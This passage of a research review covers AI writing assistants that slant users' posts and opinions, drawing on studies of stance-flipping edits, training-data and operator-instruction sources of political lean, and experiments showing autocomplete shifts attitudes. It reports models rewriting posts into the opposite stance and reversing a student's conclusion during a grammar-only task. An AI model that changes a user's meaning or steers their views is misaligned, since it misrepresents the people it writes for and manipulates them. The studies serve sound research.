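| Gun control | 0% | 32% | 1% | 21% |
| Hillary Clinton | 1% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
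| Death penalty | 22% | 0% | 11% | 2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna changed sides less often than Gemma on most topics, but usually in the same direction. Some of these directions match the Democratic lean in IssueBench. But a party lean can't explain why Gemma favoured both Clinton and Trump. A positivity bias could explain this, because a request to make a post more engaging may turn insults into praise whoever the target is. For example, Qwen3 32B changed a post asking whether the country was desperate enough to consider "a 60+ woman as president" into a tribute to experience and resilience.

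The same bias might explain why atheism was an exception. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the models for statements about atheism, the models wrote favourable ones, but their edits moved posts against it. Posts in favour of atheism often mock religion, and making them more pleasant can remove their point. For example, Gemma rewrote a post that said Jesus "wasn't real" to say that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today".

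Tsirtsis and colleagues compared the opinions that five of the models stated on the six topics of the Twitter posts with the lean of those models' edits, and found a correlation of 0.41. Stated opinions therefore account for only about a sixth of the variation in lean (0.41 squared is 0.17), so asking a chatbot for its views is a poor way to predict how it will edit someone else's text. The researchers also use a mathematical model to explore how such edits might spread through a social network.

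### Stronger opinions or clearer wording?

All of these scores come from programs, and polishing a post changes its style as well as its content, so a classifier might score clearer wording as a stronger opinion. The simplest form of this objection fails because clearer wording should make both sides more emphatic, which would leave the average lean near zero, and it wouldn't move posts to the other side.

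The classifiers may mistake a change in wording for a change in opinion, because they compare each text with the average of the human posts for and against the topic. If opponents of feminism in the sample wrote more crudely than supporters, removing crude language would raise a post's score even if its opinion stayed the same. Other studies have found similar errors. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that rewording a political statement without changing its meaning can change how a language model judges its stance. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), polishing scientific claims changed the scores they received from programs that check claims against evidence, although human annotators agreed that the meaning rarely changed.

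Tsirtsis and colleagues tested their measure by adding a political identity to Gemma's instructions, in steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The scores shifted as expected, and the lean in favour of abortion reversed under the more conservative identities. This shows that the measure responds to real differences in stance, but not that its zero point is right, since scores that were all too high or too low by the same amount would still shift.

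The classifiers agreed with human labels on 82% to 93% of the human-written texts, depending on the topic, but nobody checked their accuracy on the edited texts. The atheism scores look less reliable, and may partly measure how religious a text sounds. One writer joked about being scared of becoming a vicar, and Gemma 3 27B made the post more devout. The post's score fell from 0.231 to 0.061, further "against atheism", though neither version mentions atheism.

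Reading the texts removes some of the doubt. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder into one with #ProChoice, a change of side that a reader can see without a classifier. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often. Having people rate a random sample without knowing which version was the original would settle most of the question. For now, the direction of the lean is credible on topics like feminism, where the changes of side were so one-sided, but its exact size is uncertain.

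A comparison with human editing also suggests that polishing isn't the whole explanation. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models the first drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, along with the expert comments each student had received before revising. The students' revisions changed the essays' embeddings slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and in a common direction, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards support for self-driving cars.

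One student had concluded that the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready. Anthropic's Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. The conclusion that follows, that America is not ready, no longer makes sense. But the model had also received the expert's comments on content, so its task was less clear than "fix the grammar" suggests.

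An edit that makes wording clearer can also make a claim stronger. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that replaces "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". The new phrase is more precise, but a true value of 1.49% would contradict it while fitting the original. Removing a writer's "perhaps" for clarity likewise changes the opinion expressed.

### Where the lean comes from

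The first source is the text a model learns from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly published models. Only about 5% of the documents used in the initial training took a political side. Among these, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the smaller sets of examples used for later training, the ratio reached 6.3 to 1. In one test on news articles, their classifier missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so classification errors are unlikely to explain the imbalance.

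The training text's stances on eight policy issues also correlated strongly, at 0.88, with the models' stances. Most models already had these stances before the later training. A correlation across eight issues can't prove that the text caused them, and the researchers didn't test this by training a model on balanced data. But the explanation is plausible, and an imbalance in the text can become larger in the suggestions users see, as in the Saturday shift.

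Human ratings are the second source. After the initial training, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This stage can introduce both raters' tastes and accidental patterns in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to predict preferences favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time, and traced such tendencies to patterns in the ratings.

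Training on ratings doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of starting model affects the scores even when the ratings are identical. They had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". A company that collects its own ratings may therefore still inherit some values from whoever trained the model it started with.

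Developers also write rules, which can reduce a lean or create one. Google's rule for adding a refusal to Smart Reply reduced a lean the model had learned from e-mail. Other rules may create a lean without mentioning politics. Röttger and colleagues note that models may support same-sex marriage because OpenAI asks them to "encourage fairness and kindness" in its published rules, rather than because Democrats support it. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether Qwen's texts on China reflect a rule, the training text or something else.

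The last source is the operator, the company that builds a model into a product and writes its standing instructions. There is experimental evidence that the operator has a causal effect. On the social network X, users can press a button, "Explain this post", to get background on a post from the model Grok. X has published the instructions for this feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce it and change one guideline at a time.

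The researchers used 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok returned three claims about each post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified which side each claim supported. For the posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For the posts against, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support between the two kinds of post at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

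The instructions contained four guidelines. Three were to provide relevant context, avoid stating the obvious, and use scientific evidence. The other was to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while staying objective. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects.) Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap by about 20 points. Without it, the researchers found no statistically significant lean.

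The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so its author may not have foreseen this effect. The test covers one topic and uses posts from 2016, and no people checked GPT-5.4's judgements. Still, the guideline changed while the posts and the model stayed the same, so the test is stronger evidence of where a lean comes from than a correlation between training text and output. Readers, not writers, see the explanations, but an operator can just as easily give a writing assistant a similar guideline.

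### What a good default would be

Calling a lean a fault requires a standard for what the assistant should have done instead. Researchers and developers appeal to at least four: neutrality between sides, faithfulness to the writer, factual accuracy and fit with the local culture. A post from Tsirtsis and colleagues' collection shows how these conflict. Someone had written sarcastically to the United Nations about ice cracking in summer, "SO ALARMING", and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Asked to improve the post, Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, wrote about "new research" on thinning Arctic ice, called it alarming without sarcasm and ended with #ClimateAction. The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974.

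This edit is about as unfaithful as it could be, because the writer would be publishing the opposite of their opinion. A faithful editor would have sharpened the joke and kept the hashtag, but climate change is not a hoax, so that would have made a false claim more effective. An editor committed to accuracy would remove or correct the claim. Ministral's version doesn't fully meet that standard either, because it adds a mention of new research that isn't in the original.

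Neutrality is a separate aim. It could mean presenting both sides, which would suit neither the writer nor the evidence, or helping believers and sceptics equally well, which would again mean suggesting the false claim. Cultural fit mainly concerns tone. Sarcasm towards an international body may be normal on American Twitter but rude where people expect deference, whatever the post says about the climate.

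Each standard also has its own problems. Neutrality requires someone to decide which questions are open, because almost nobody wants a balanced essay on the Holocaust. Neutrality can also erase people's views. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, some with a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who let the chatbot write much of the text than among those who wrote alone. The people who relied on the chatbot had chosen to do so and may have had weaker opinions to begin with, but they also said the essays sounded less like them.

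Accuracy is a workable standard for suggestions about whether the climate is warming, but not about whether the death penalty is just. Training for accuracy may also affect a model's politics. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Fulay and others which found that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. An assistant fitted to local culture might suggest Diwali before Christmas to someone in Delhi, but that guess would misjudge people there who celebrate Christmas. Fitting a model to a country may also mean fitting it to what that country's government allows people to say, and Qwen's texts on internet restrictions may be an example.

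Faithfulness is the most natural standard for editing, because an edit can be checked against the writer's text. An assistant could keep the climate post's meaning and separately tell the writer that the claim is false. The standard is less helpful at the start of a text. Someone who has typed only "My favourite food is" hasn't yet expressed a preference, so suggesting either pizza or biryani would be a guess.

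## Larger experiments on attitudes, and why writing may change them, 2026

The 2023 experiment left open whether slanted completions also shift opinions on other topics, and whether reading the same arguments would have shifted opinions as much as writing with them. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell, took up both questions with five colleagues, including Jakesch and Naaman. Their two experiments, with 2,582 people in all, were published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In both, people who wrote with a slanted assistant ended up with opinions closer to the position it favored.

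In the Cornell announcement, which Neuroscience News reprints in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Naaman says he returned to the subject partly because autocomplete had spread and its suggestions had grown from a few words to whole e-mails. In 2023 people had also asked him why anyone would bias an AI on purpose, and he thought deliberate bias had since become very plausible.

### Standardized tests and four political questions

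*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second saw completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a list of the model's arguments for testing, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, which made the purpose harder to guess.

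According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, answers ran from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"). People who used the assistant ended almost half a point closer to its side than people who wrote alone. The average would differ by the same amount if nearly half of them had moved one step toward that side.

This effect is probably larger than the one in 2023. Answers to five-point opinion questions often have a standard deviation between 1 and 1.5, which would make the shift roughly 0.3 to 0.45 SD, compared with about 0.2 SD for social media. People may have had less settled views on testing, or the newer model may have produced better arguments.

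The list shifted attitudes less than the completions did. If the arguments alone had caused the shift, it shouldn't have mattered where people read them. This partly answers the objection that a leaflet might have been just as effective in 2023. But the list and the completions differed in several ways. People read the list before they wrote, whereas the completions appeared one at a time as they wrote and continued the sentence in progress. It is also easier to skim a list than to ignore grey text at the cursor.

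Dolan takes the result as a sign that typing alongside the program shapes people's thoughts more than reading does. The researchers are more cautious in their abstract, writing only that the influence is "not fully explained" by the suggestions making slanted information easier to recall.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They randomly assigned them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4. It leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on felons' voting rights and fracking. When one participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view," the assistant suggested that it should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

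People with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, and the control group did not. This comparison provides the baseline that was missing in 2023 and shows that writing alone didn't change the average opinion. The interval of several weeks also made people less likely to remember their first answers and stick to them.

The shift appeared across topics and among people of different political leanings, according to the announcement. The suggestions on each topic slanted only one way, so nobody received arguments for the death penalty, for example. The experiment therefore can't show whether liberal or conservative suggestions are more persuasive, because any difference could come from the topics.

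Naaman told Science News that as few as 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could change the outcome of an election. That may be true of a very close race, but these experiments measured survey answers about policy, and someone who becomes less sure about fracking may still vote for the same party.

### Warnings before and after

About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". This question has the same flaw as the 2023 question, so more people may have noticed the slant than this figure suggests. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

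The researchers expected people to resist the slant if they knew about it. Research on misinformation had found that warning people beforehand, or correcting a false claim afterwards, can protect them. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others just after they finished. Neither notice reduced the shift, as Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

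One possible reason is that a slanted argument is harder to correct for than a false claim. Readers can reject a headline once they learn it is false, but a writer who learns that an assistant is biased against fracking restrictions may still find each of its arguments sound. The bias lies in the arguments it leaves out, and the writer would have to think of those to correct for it. People who are sure that the assistant didn't influence them also have no reason to revise their answers when they see the later notice.

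The warnings may also have had a small effect that the experiment missed. If the 1,097 people were spread evenly over four groups (no assistant, assistant only, early notice and late notice), each group had about 270 members. Comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of 0.24 SD or more, or a somewhat smaller one using the earlier measurement. If the assistant shifted attitudes by 0.35 SD, the experiment could easily have missed a warning that removed a third of that shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that information about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" its influence. She wonders whether warnings have to appear alongside the suggestions to work.

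### People who accepted nothing

Roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions. Press reports present the shift in their attitudes as one of the study's most striking results. Dolan reports that these participants shifted too, which is a different claim from saying that average attitudes shifted when the researchers included them. The average could shift even if none of them changed their minds. If the other 70% moved by 0.65 points, the average for everyone would shift by 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.46 points, which is also "almost half a point".

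The second claim is more interesting because it would mean that seeing suggestions is enough to change attitudes. It is also harder to establish. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group as a whole even before the experiment.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose half the participants oppose testing and would answer 2, the other half favour it and would answer 4, and the assistant changes nobody's mind. The control group then averages 3. Of 500 people with the assistant, 150 accept none of its suggestions.

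If 100 of the 150 are opponents who disliked the suggestions, the 150 will average 2.67, and the assistant will seem to have moved them away from the position it suggested. If 100 are supporters who had plenty of arguments of their own, the average will be 3.33, and the assistant will seem to have persuaded them.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, call this post-treatment bias and show that it can be of any size and in either direction. In their example, a researcher tests whether a civics class increases voting, but looks only at students who have little interest in politics afterwards. Students who are still uninterested after taking the class are harder to interest in politics than uninterested students who didn't take it, so the class might seem to reduce voting even if it works. They also reviewed 75 experimental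 articles from three leading political science journals and found some version of this mistake in nearly half.

Here the bias is more likely to hide a shift than to create one. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted less text when the assistant contradicted them, so those who accepted none were probably more opposed to its side than average. Measuring opinions beforehand, as in the second experiment, also helps because researchers can track how each person changes. But people who refuse all help may still differ from others in how readily they change their minds. The result is a good reason to suspect that exposure alone has an effect, and a randomised test could settle whether it does.

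### Judging suggestions instead of thinking up ideas

A rejected suggestion could still matter if it changes what the writer thinks about next. Bhat and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 19 interviews. Each participant wrote a post about social media with an assistant and then joined a video call of 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer replayed the writing session on screen, including every suggestion, and paused it to ask what the writer had been thinking.

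In standard accounts of writing, a writer searches memory for an idea, puts it into words and then judges the result. Many of the participants had started this way. One remembered making friends during the pandemic, and another thought of his wife, who had lost friends in political arguments online. But the assistant displayed its text when a writer paused for a second or two, often to think. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

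Reading suggestions replaced remembering partly because it was easier. Participants said that coming up with a sentence took more effort than deciding whether they agreed with one. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, in which people get their ideas by responding to suggestions, and describe it in three steps. First, the suggestion catches the writer's attention. The writer then decides whether to include it, mainly based on whether they agree with it. Finally, they adapt the text by changing the wording or adding an example from their own life.

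The second step lets people reject whatever they don't believe, but it doesn't fully protect them from a slanted assistant, because people often agree with arguments on both sides. Suppose a writer would accept six benefits and six harms of social media if asked about each, but might remember only three of each when writing alone. If an assistant suggests five harms in a row, she agrees with all five, and by then her post is long enough. She believes every sentence in it, but it gives a one-sided account of her opinion.

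One participant had planned to write mostly about the positives, but the assistant suggested fake news, mental health and harassment, and the participant accepted these points because "they weren't wrong". Another reported thinking less about the advantages as the suggestions went on. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the finding that news media influence which issues people consider important, even when they don't change people's opinions on those issues.

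Participants who adapted a suggestion were usually still influenced by it. One accepted the claim that "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall", unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. This made the claim more modest, but it was still based on the assistant's position. Others added stories from work or family life to points they hadn't thought of themselves. Two participants who disliked a suggestion wrote arguments against it, so the assistant still determined what they wrote about.

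Participants' reactions also diverged over time. Two came to trust the assistant, and one of them began pressing tab without reading to the end of the sentence. Three others found it constantly intrusive, and one typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing. Participants generally felt in control, but a few noticed signs of the assistant's influence. One called it "skewed in its agenda", and another saw that the post had drifted from a neutral position but didn't mind, because they could always take the words back.

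Interviews like these can explain an effect but can't measure it. Nobody described writing without an assistant, so the interviews can't show how often a writer's thoughts would have wandered anyway. The interview guide also included the question "What did the suggestion make you think?", which assumes it made the writer think something. And the researchers chose an assistant with a strong lean and frequent suggestions so that its influence would be easy to see.

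Bhat and colleagues analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, using 20 topics. For each of the two assistants, they compared each topic's share of the suggestions with its share of the finished text.

| | All text in the posts | Only words people typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in a topic's share of the text when its share of suggestions is ten percentage points higher | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
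| Share of the variation between topics that the suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion a person saw about it | 4.4 | 1.95 |

According to the last row, people typed a little under half of the additional words themselves, so accepted text alone can't account for the whole relationship. As with the odds reported earlier, some of the influence must run from people's writing to the suggestions. Some topics are also common, so both people and models will mention friends and family in a post about social media.

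The assistants changed which subjects people covered, even if the number of words per suggestion is uncertain. This narrower conclusion is better supported because it relies on the random assignment. Compared with the control group, people with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Naaman told Science News that, as a precaution, he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

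### Five explanations for the change in attitude

Changing what a post is about does not necessarily change the writer's mind. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological cause of the attitude shift, but named cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as candidates. The researchers behind the 2023 experiment had also considered new information and social conformity. The circumstances in which the shift should shrink depend on which explanation is correct.

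| Explanation | Why the attitude would change | When the shift should be smaller |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The suggestions contain convincing arguments the writer didn't know | The writer already knows the arguments |
| Social conformity | The writer goes along with a source that seems expert or expects agreement | The writer learns that the source is biased |
| Cognitive dissonance | Having written something against one's own view is uncomfortable, and changing the view relieves the discomfort | The text agrees with the writer's view, or the writer had no choice |
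| Self-perception | The writer looks at the text and concludes "this must be what I think" | The writer already has a firm view, or doesn't regard the text as their own |
| Biased scanning | The writer has been thinking of one side's arguments, which come to mind first when the survey asks | The writer thinks of the other side's arguments before answering |

New information is the easiest of these explanations to doubt as a full one, because the list of arguments had a weaker effect than the completions. In the interviews, people mostly described suggestions as reminders. The participant who accepted the points about fake news and harassment said they were things "we know are real issues". In the 2023 experiment, posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas the researchers would have expected persuasion by argument to build up gradually. This is weak evidence,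 since a single accepted suggestion can slant a first sentence whether or not it convinces the writer.

Conformity is consistent with people's respect for the assistant. Most participants in 2023 thought it had expertise, and one interviewee in 2026 "started believing in it" because it wrote like someone who had researched the subject. People judging faces also changed their answers far more often when they thought a second opinion came from AI. But people who conform to an expert's view should do so less after learning that the expert is biased, and the warnings made no measurable difference. Conformity may still explain why people considered the suggestions at all.

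### Writing against one's own view

Cognitive dissonance is the most famous of the five explanations, but recent evidence has weakened the standard case for it. In the classic experiments, researchers had students write an essay against their own opinion. They simply told some students to write it and reminded others that they could refuse. The students who were reminded later moved closer to the essay's position than those who were not. The usual interpretation was that students without a choice could blame the experimenter, while the others had to explain their behaviour to themselves.

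Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most wrote in favour of raising tuition fees at their own university, though nearly all of them opposed the increase. A control group suggested other policies for the university to look into. Most laboratories had asked the students for their opinions at least a week earlier.

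| | Essay against own view, free to refuse | Essay against own view, instructed | Neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in attitude (nine-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Discomfort while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

Writing the essay shifted attitudes by about 0.3 SD more than writing a neutral one. The neutral group moved too, perhaps because students started so near the bottom of the scale that random variation could only raise their answers. The freedom to refuse made no difference, although students in that group felt freer.

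The results on discomfort didn't match the theory's prediction either. Students felt more discomfort when they argued against their own view, but among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable ended up the least favourable to the policy. The study therefore offers little support for discomfort as the cause of attitude change. It doesn't refute the theory, though, because if changing one's mind relieves discomfort, the students who changed their minds might have reported less of it by the end.

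The researchers still see some support for the theory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that the difference between the two kinds of essay "tends to support the core hypothesis", because only one of them contradicted the students' views. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free students said they had felt. Attitudes moved toward the essay's position only among students who reported a lot of freedom, as the theory predicts. But students rated their freedom after writing, and the level of freedom they felt was not randomly assigned. A student who found the arguments for higher fees convincing might also have felt less pressure to write them, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with people who accepted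 no suggestions.

Arguing for a side changes attitudes even without AI, and by an amount close to the shifts in the co-writing experiments. For writing assistants, this may be the more useful result. Dissonance theory fits co-writing poorly because it applies when people notice a conflict between what they wrote and what they believe, and the interviewed writers mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with.

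### Inferring a view, or remembering one side

Self-perception doesn't require a conflict, because on this account people with no settled opinion infer one from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. This fits with participants treating the finished text as their own, and could explain why those in 2023 remembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's side. It fits the death penalty less well, since many people have firm views on that issue, though an online sample may include plenty who don't.

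Vaidis and colleagues argue that the students' discomfort contradicts self-perception theory. That seems too strong, because the theory is compatible with discomfort even though it doesn't require it. A student could feel uneasy about an essay and separately infer an opinion from it.

Even a solid finding that attitudes shifted among people who accepted no suggestions wouldn't rule out self-perception or dissonance. Their text contains none of the assistant's words, but judging by the logs, people also type more about topics they have seen suggested. Someone who rejects every completion may still write a more one-sided essay than they otherwise would have, and then infer their own views from it. Such an essay could also cause dissonance.

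According to the biased scanning account, opinions change earlier, while people are searching for arguments. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, found that people's opinions can shift before they have written anything. He asked 50 students whether a university education should be general or specialised, then randomly assigned each a side to defend in an essay. The students judged whether ten statements on the question were valid and gave their opinions again. The experiment ended before they wrote the essays.

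Students who expected to argue for specialisation averaged 12.0 on a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured specialisation, while those who expected to argue for a general education averaged 9.4. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the statements on their side and rejected the others. Those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about equal numbers from both sides. Greenwald concluded that preparing to argue for the other side makes people judge its arguments more fairly. The students had no text from which to infer an opinion. However, the sample was small, and the students knew which side they had to take, whereas nobody assigns a side to a person using autocomplete.

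Of the five explanations, biased scanning agrees best with what the interviewed writers described. Its simplest version doesn't explain why the list, which also reminded people of one side's arguments, had less effect than the completions. Just reading the arguments may have less effect than working with them. People who saw completions considered the arguments one by one, fitted them into sentences and backed them up with their own experiences, all of which should make the arguments easier to remember later.

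Greenwald lists two ideas that would also give completions an advantage over a list. People may accept an argument more readily if they think it is their own, and they can tailor it to what they already believe. Bhat and colleagues also suggest that writers may partly persuade themselves. This is the most plausible account on present evidence, but it combines several processes that nobody has tested separately in co-writing.

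### Experiments that could tell them apart

The simplest test would be to show the same kind of completions to two randomly chosen groups and let only one insert the text with the tab key. If both groups' attitudes shifted equally, the change would not depend on having the assistant's words in one's essay. A third group could watch a replay of someone else's session, with the same suggestions at the same moments, and write nothing. This would be a better comparison than a list, because timing and content would match. A smaller shift in this group would show that composing the text matters.

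Researchers could test self-perception, the idea that people infer their opinions from what they have written, by marking the assistant's words in the finished essay for half of the writers just before the survey. If the idea is right, writers who see the marks should discount those words when they judge their own opinions. Mentioning the assistant's bias, as the 2026 experiment did, doesn't show writers which sentences to discount.

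If biased scanning causes the shift, the shift should shrink when people first have to list three arguments for the other side. People who instead changed their opinion to relieve discomfort would have less reason to change it back. Because new arguments can also persuade, a control group that never had an assistant would have to make the same list to show how much the exercise alone changes opinions.

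To test for conformity, researchers could show all participants the same completions but tell some that they come from an expert system and others that they come from a program that picks arguments at random. To test for the effect of new information, researchers could ask people weeks beforehand to write down every argument they know on a topic, then program the assistant to suggest only arguments from each person's own list. Any shift in attitudes then couldn't come from learning new arguments.

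## What readers and the public receive, 2026

An assistant also affects people who never use it, because they read what its users send and judge the users by it. In the chat experiments of 2023, people thought better of partners who sent more suggested replies. In 2026, researchers studied the same question in political writing. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had thousands of readers judge paragraphs the same people had written with and without AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues calculated how a whole population's opinions might change if many people's posts repeatedly passed through an assistant that favors one side.

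### One opinion, two paragraphs

Röttger and colleagues use "distortion" to mean the difference between how readers see a writer through AI-assisted text and through the writer's own text. Measuring it requires both texts, so the 1,501 UK adults in their main study, in June and July 2025, produced both. Each gave an opinion on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory, from a pool of 100 that was balanced between left and right. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

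One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT) then wrote a paragraph of similar length based on only one of the writer's three answers: the rating, the list of reasons or the full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this AI draft until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which version they would rather use to explain it to someone.

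Writers edited only 23% of the drafts, and most of their edits were small. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save work. In about half the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did. The low rate of editing is harder to interpret because these were paid participants with nothing at stake. People writing to an employer or under their own name in public might check a draft more carefully.

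Another 10,017 UK adults then each rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its author. The researchers did not tell them who had written the paragraphs or mention AI. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of drafts that writers liked less than their own version, since people probably wouldn't send those. Every remaining opinion appears in both versions, so the results can't come from differences between people who use AI and people who don't.

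### How the writers came across

| Readers' judgement of the text or its writer | Change with the AI draft (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

The friendlier and less angry tone resembles the positivity bias of suggested replies. But the assisted writers also seemed more certain and more extreme, which a bias towards agreeable wording wouldn't explain. The change in confidence is about 0.35 SD, similar to the difference in tone between the two kinds of restaurant review in 2018.

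Readers also judged the writers' backgrounds differently. With the AI draft, the odds that readers would place a writer in a higher category of education were 5.3 times as high. The factor was 4.4 for income and 4.1 for being a native English speaker. As in the social media experiment, odds make a change look larger than percentages do, but this change is large in percentages too. If readers put half of the unaided writers above some level of education, odds 5.3 times as high would raise that share to 84%, even though each writer's education was the same for both paragraphs.

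Some of this may not be distortion. Someone who is confident but writes awkwardly might seem unsure in her own words, and an AI draft could correct that impression. To check, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' judgements with the writers' own answers to the same questions. On the whole, the judgements matched those answers less closely when the paragraphs were AI-assisted.

The word is too harsh for changes in clarity and informativeness, though, because a clearer paragraph is a better one. The writers made a similar distinction when the researchers asked how acceptable they would find various changes, rating greater clarity 81 out of 100 on average and seeming more politically extreme 35. Yet they approved drafts that had both effects, so the researchers tested warnings and less distorting drafts in later studies.

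The distortion was smaller when the model received the writer's full paragraph. Averaged over the 20 attributes rated on a 0–100 scale, readers' ratings changed by 10.5 points when the model received only the writer's level of agreement with the proposal, and by 10.2 when it received the writer's reasons. With the full paragraph, they changed by 6.0 points when the model was told to "improve" it and 4.8 when told to "rewrite" it. Receiving the reasons made almost no difference, which suggests that much of the distortion comes from how a model words and expands an argument, whether the writer or the model supplies it.

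Switching products would not have helped much. The average change was between 8.6 and 8.8 points for all three models, and no two models significantly changed a judgement in opposite directions. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

### Writers who seem more alike

Readers saw the assisted writers as more similar to one another on 22 of the 29 attributes. For example, confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 24.1 for the writers' own paragraphs and 20.5 for the AI-assisted ones. This homogenises how people come across, in addition to the similarity Agarwal and colleagues found in the texts of Indian and American writers.

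The drafts changed readers' impressions of some writers far more than others. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed less confident than 90% of the others gained 18.3 points with the AI draft, while those whose own paragraphs seemed more confident than 90% gained 2.6. Part of this gap would probably appear even if the AI had done nothing. About ten people rated each paragraph, so some writers scored low because they drew harsh raters, and a second paragraph with new raters would tend to score higher. The narrower spread of ratings with AI drafts is better evidence of an uneven effect, since chance differences between raters should widen the spread equally with and without AI.

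*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in an analysis of more than 880,000 texts. Language models kept the core content of the texts they polished or rewrote but made their styles more alike. The variance of writing complexity (the square of its standard deviation) fell by between 21% and 50%, depending on the model and the collection of texts. The variance of the confidence ratings in Röttger and colleagues' study fell by 28%.

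Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays by people who had relied heavily on a chatbot contained about half as many pronouns as essays by people who wrote alone, because impersonal argument had replaced "I" and stories from the writer's own life.

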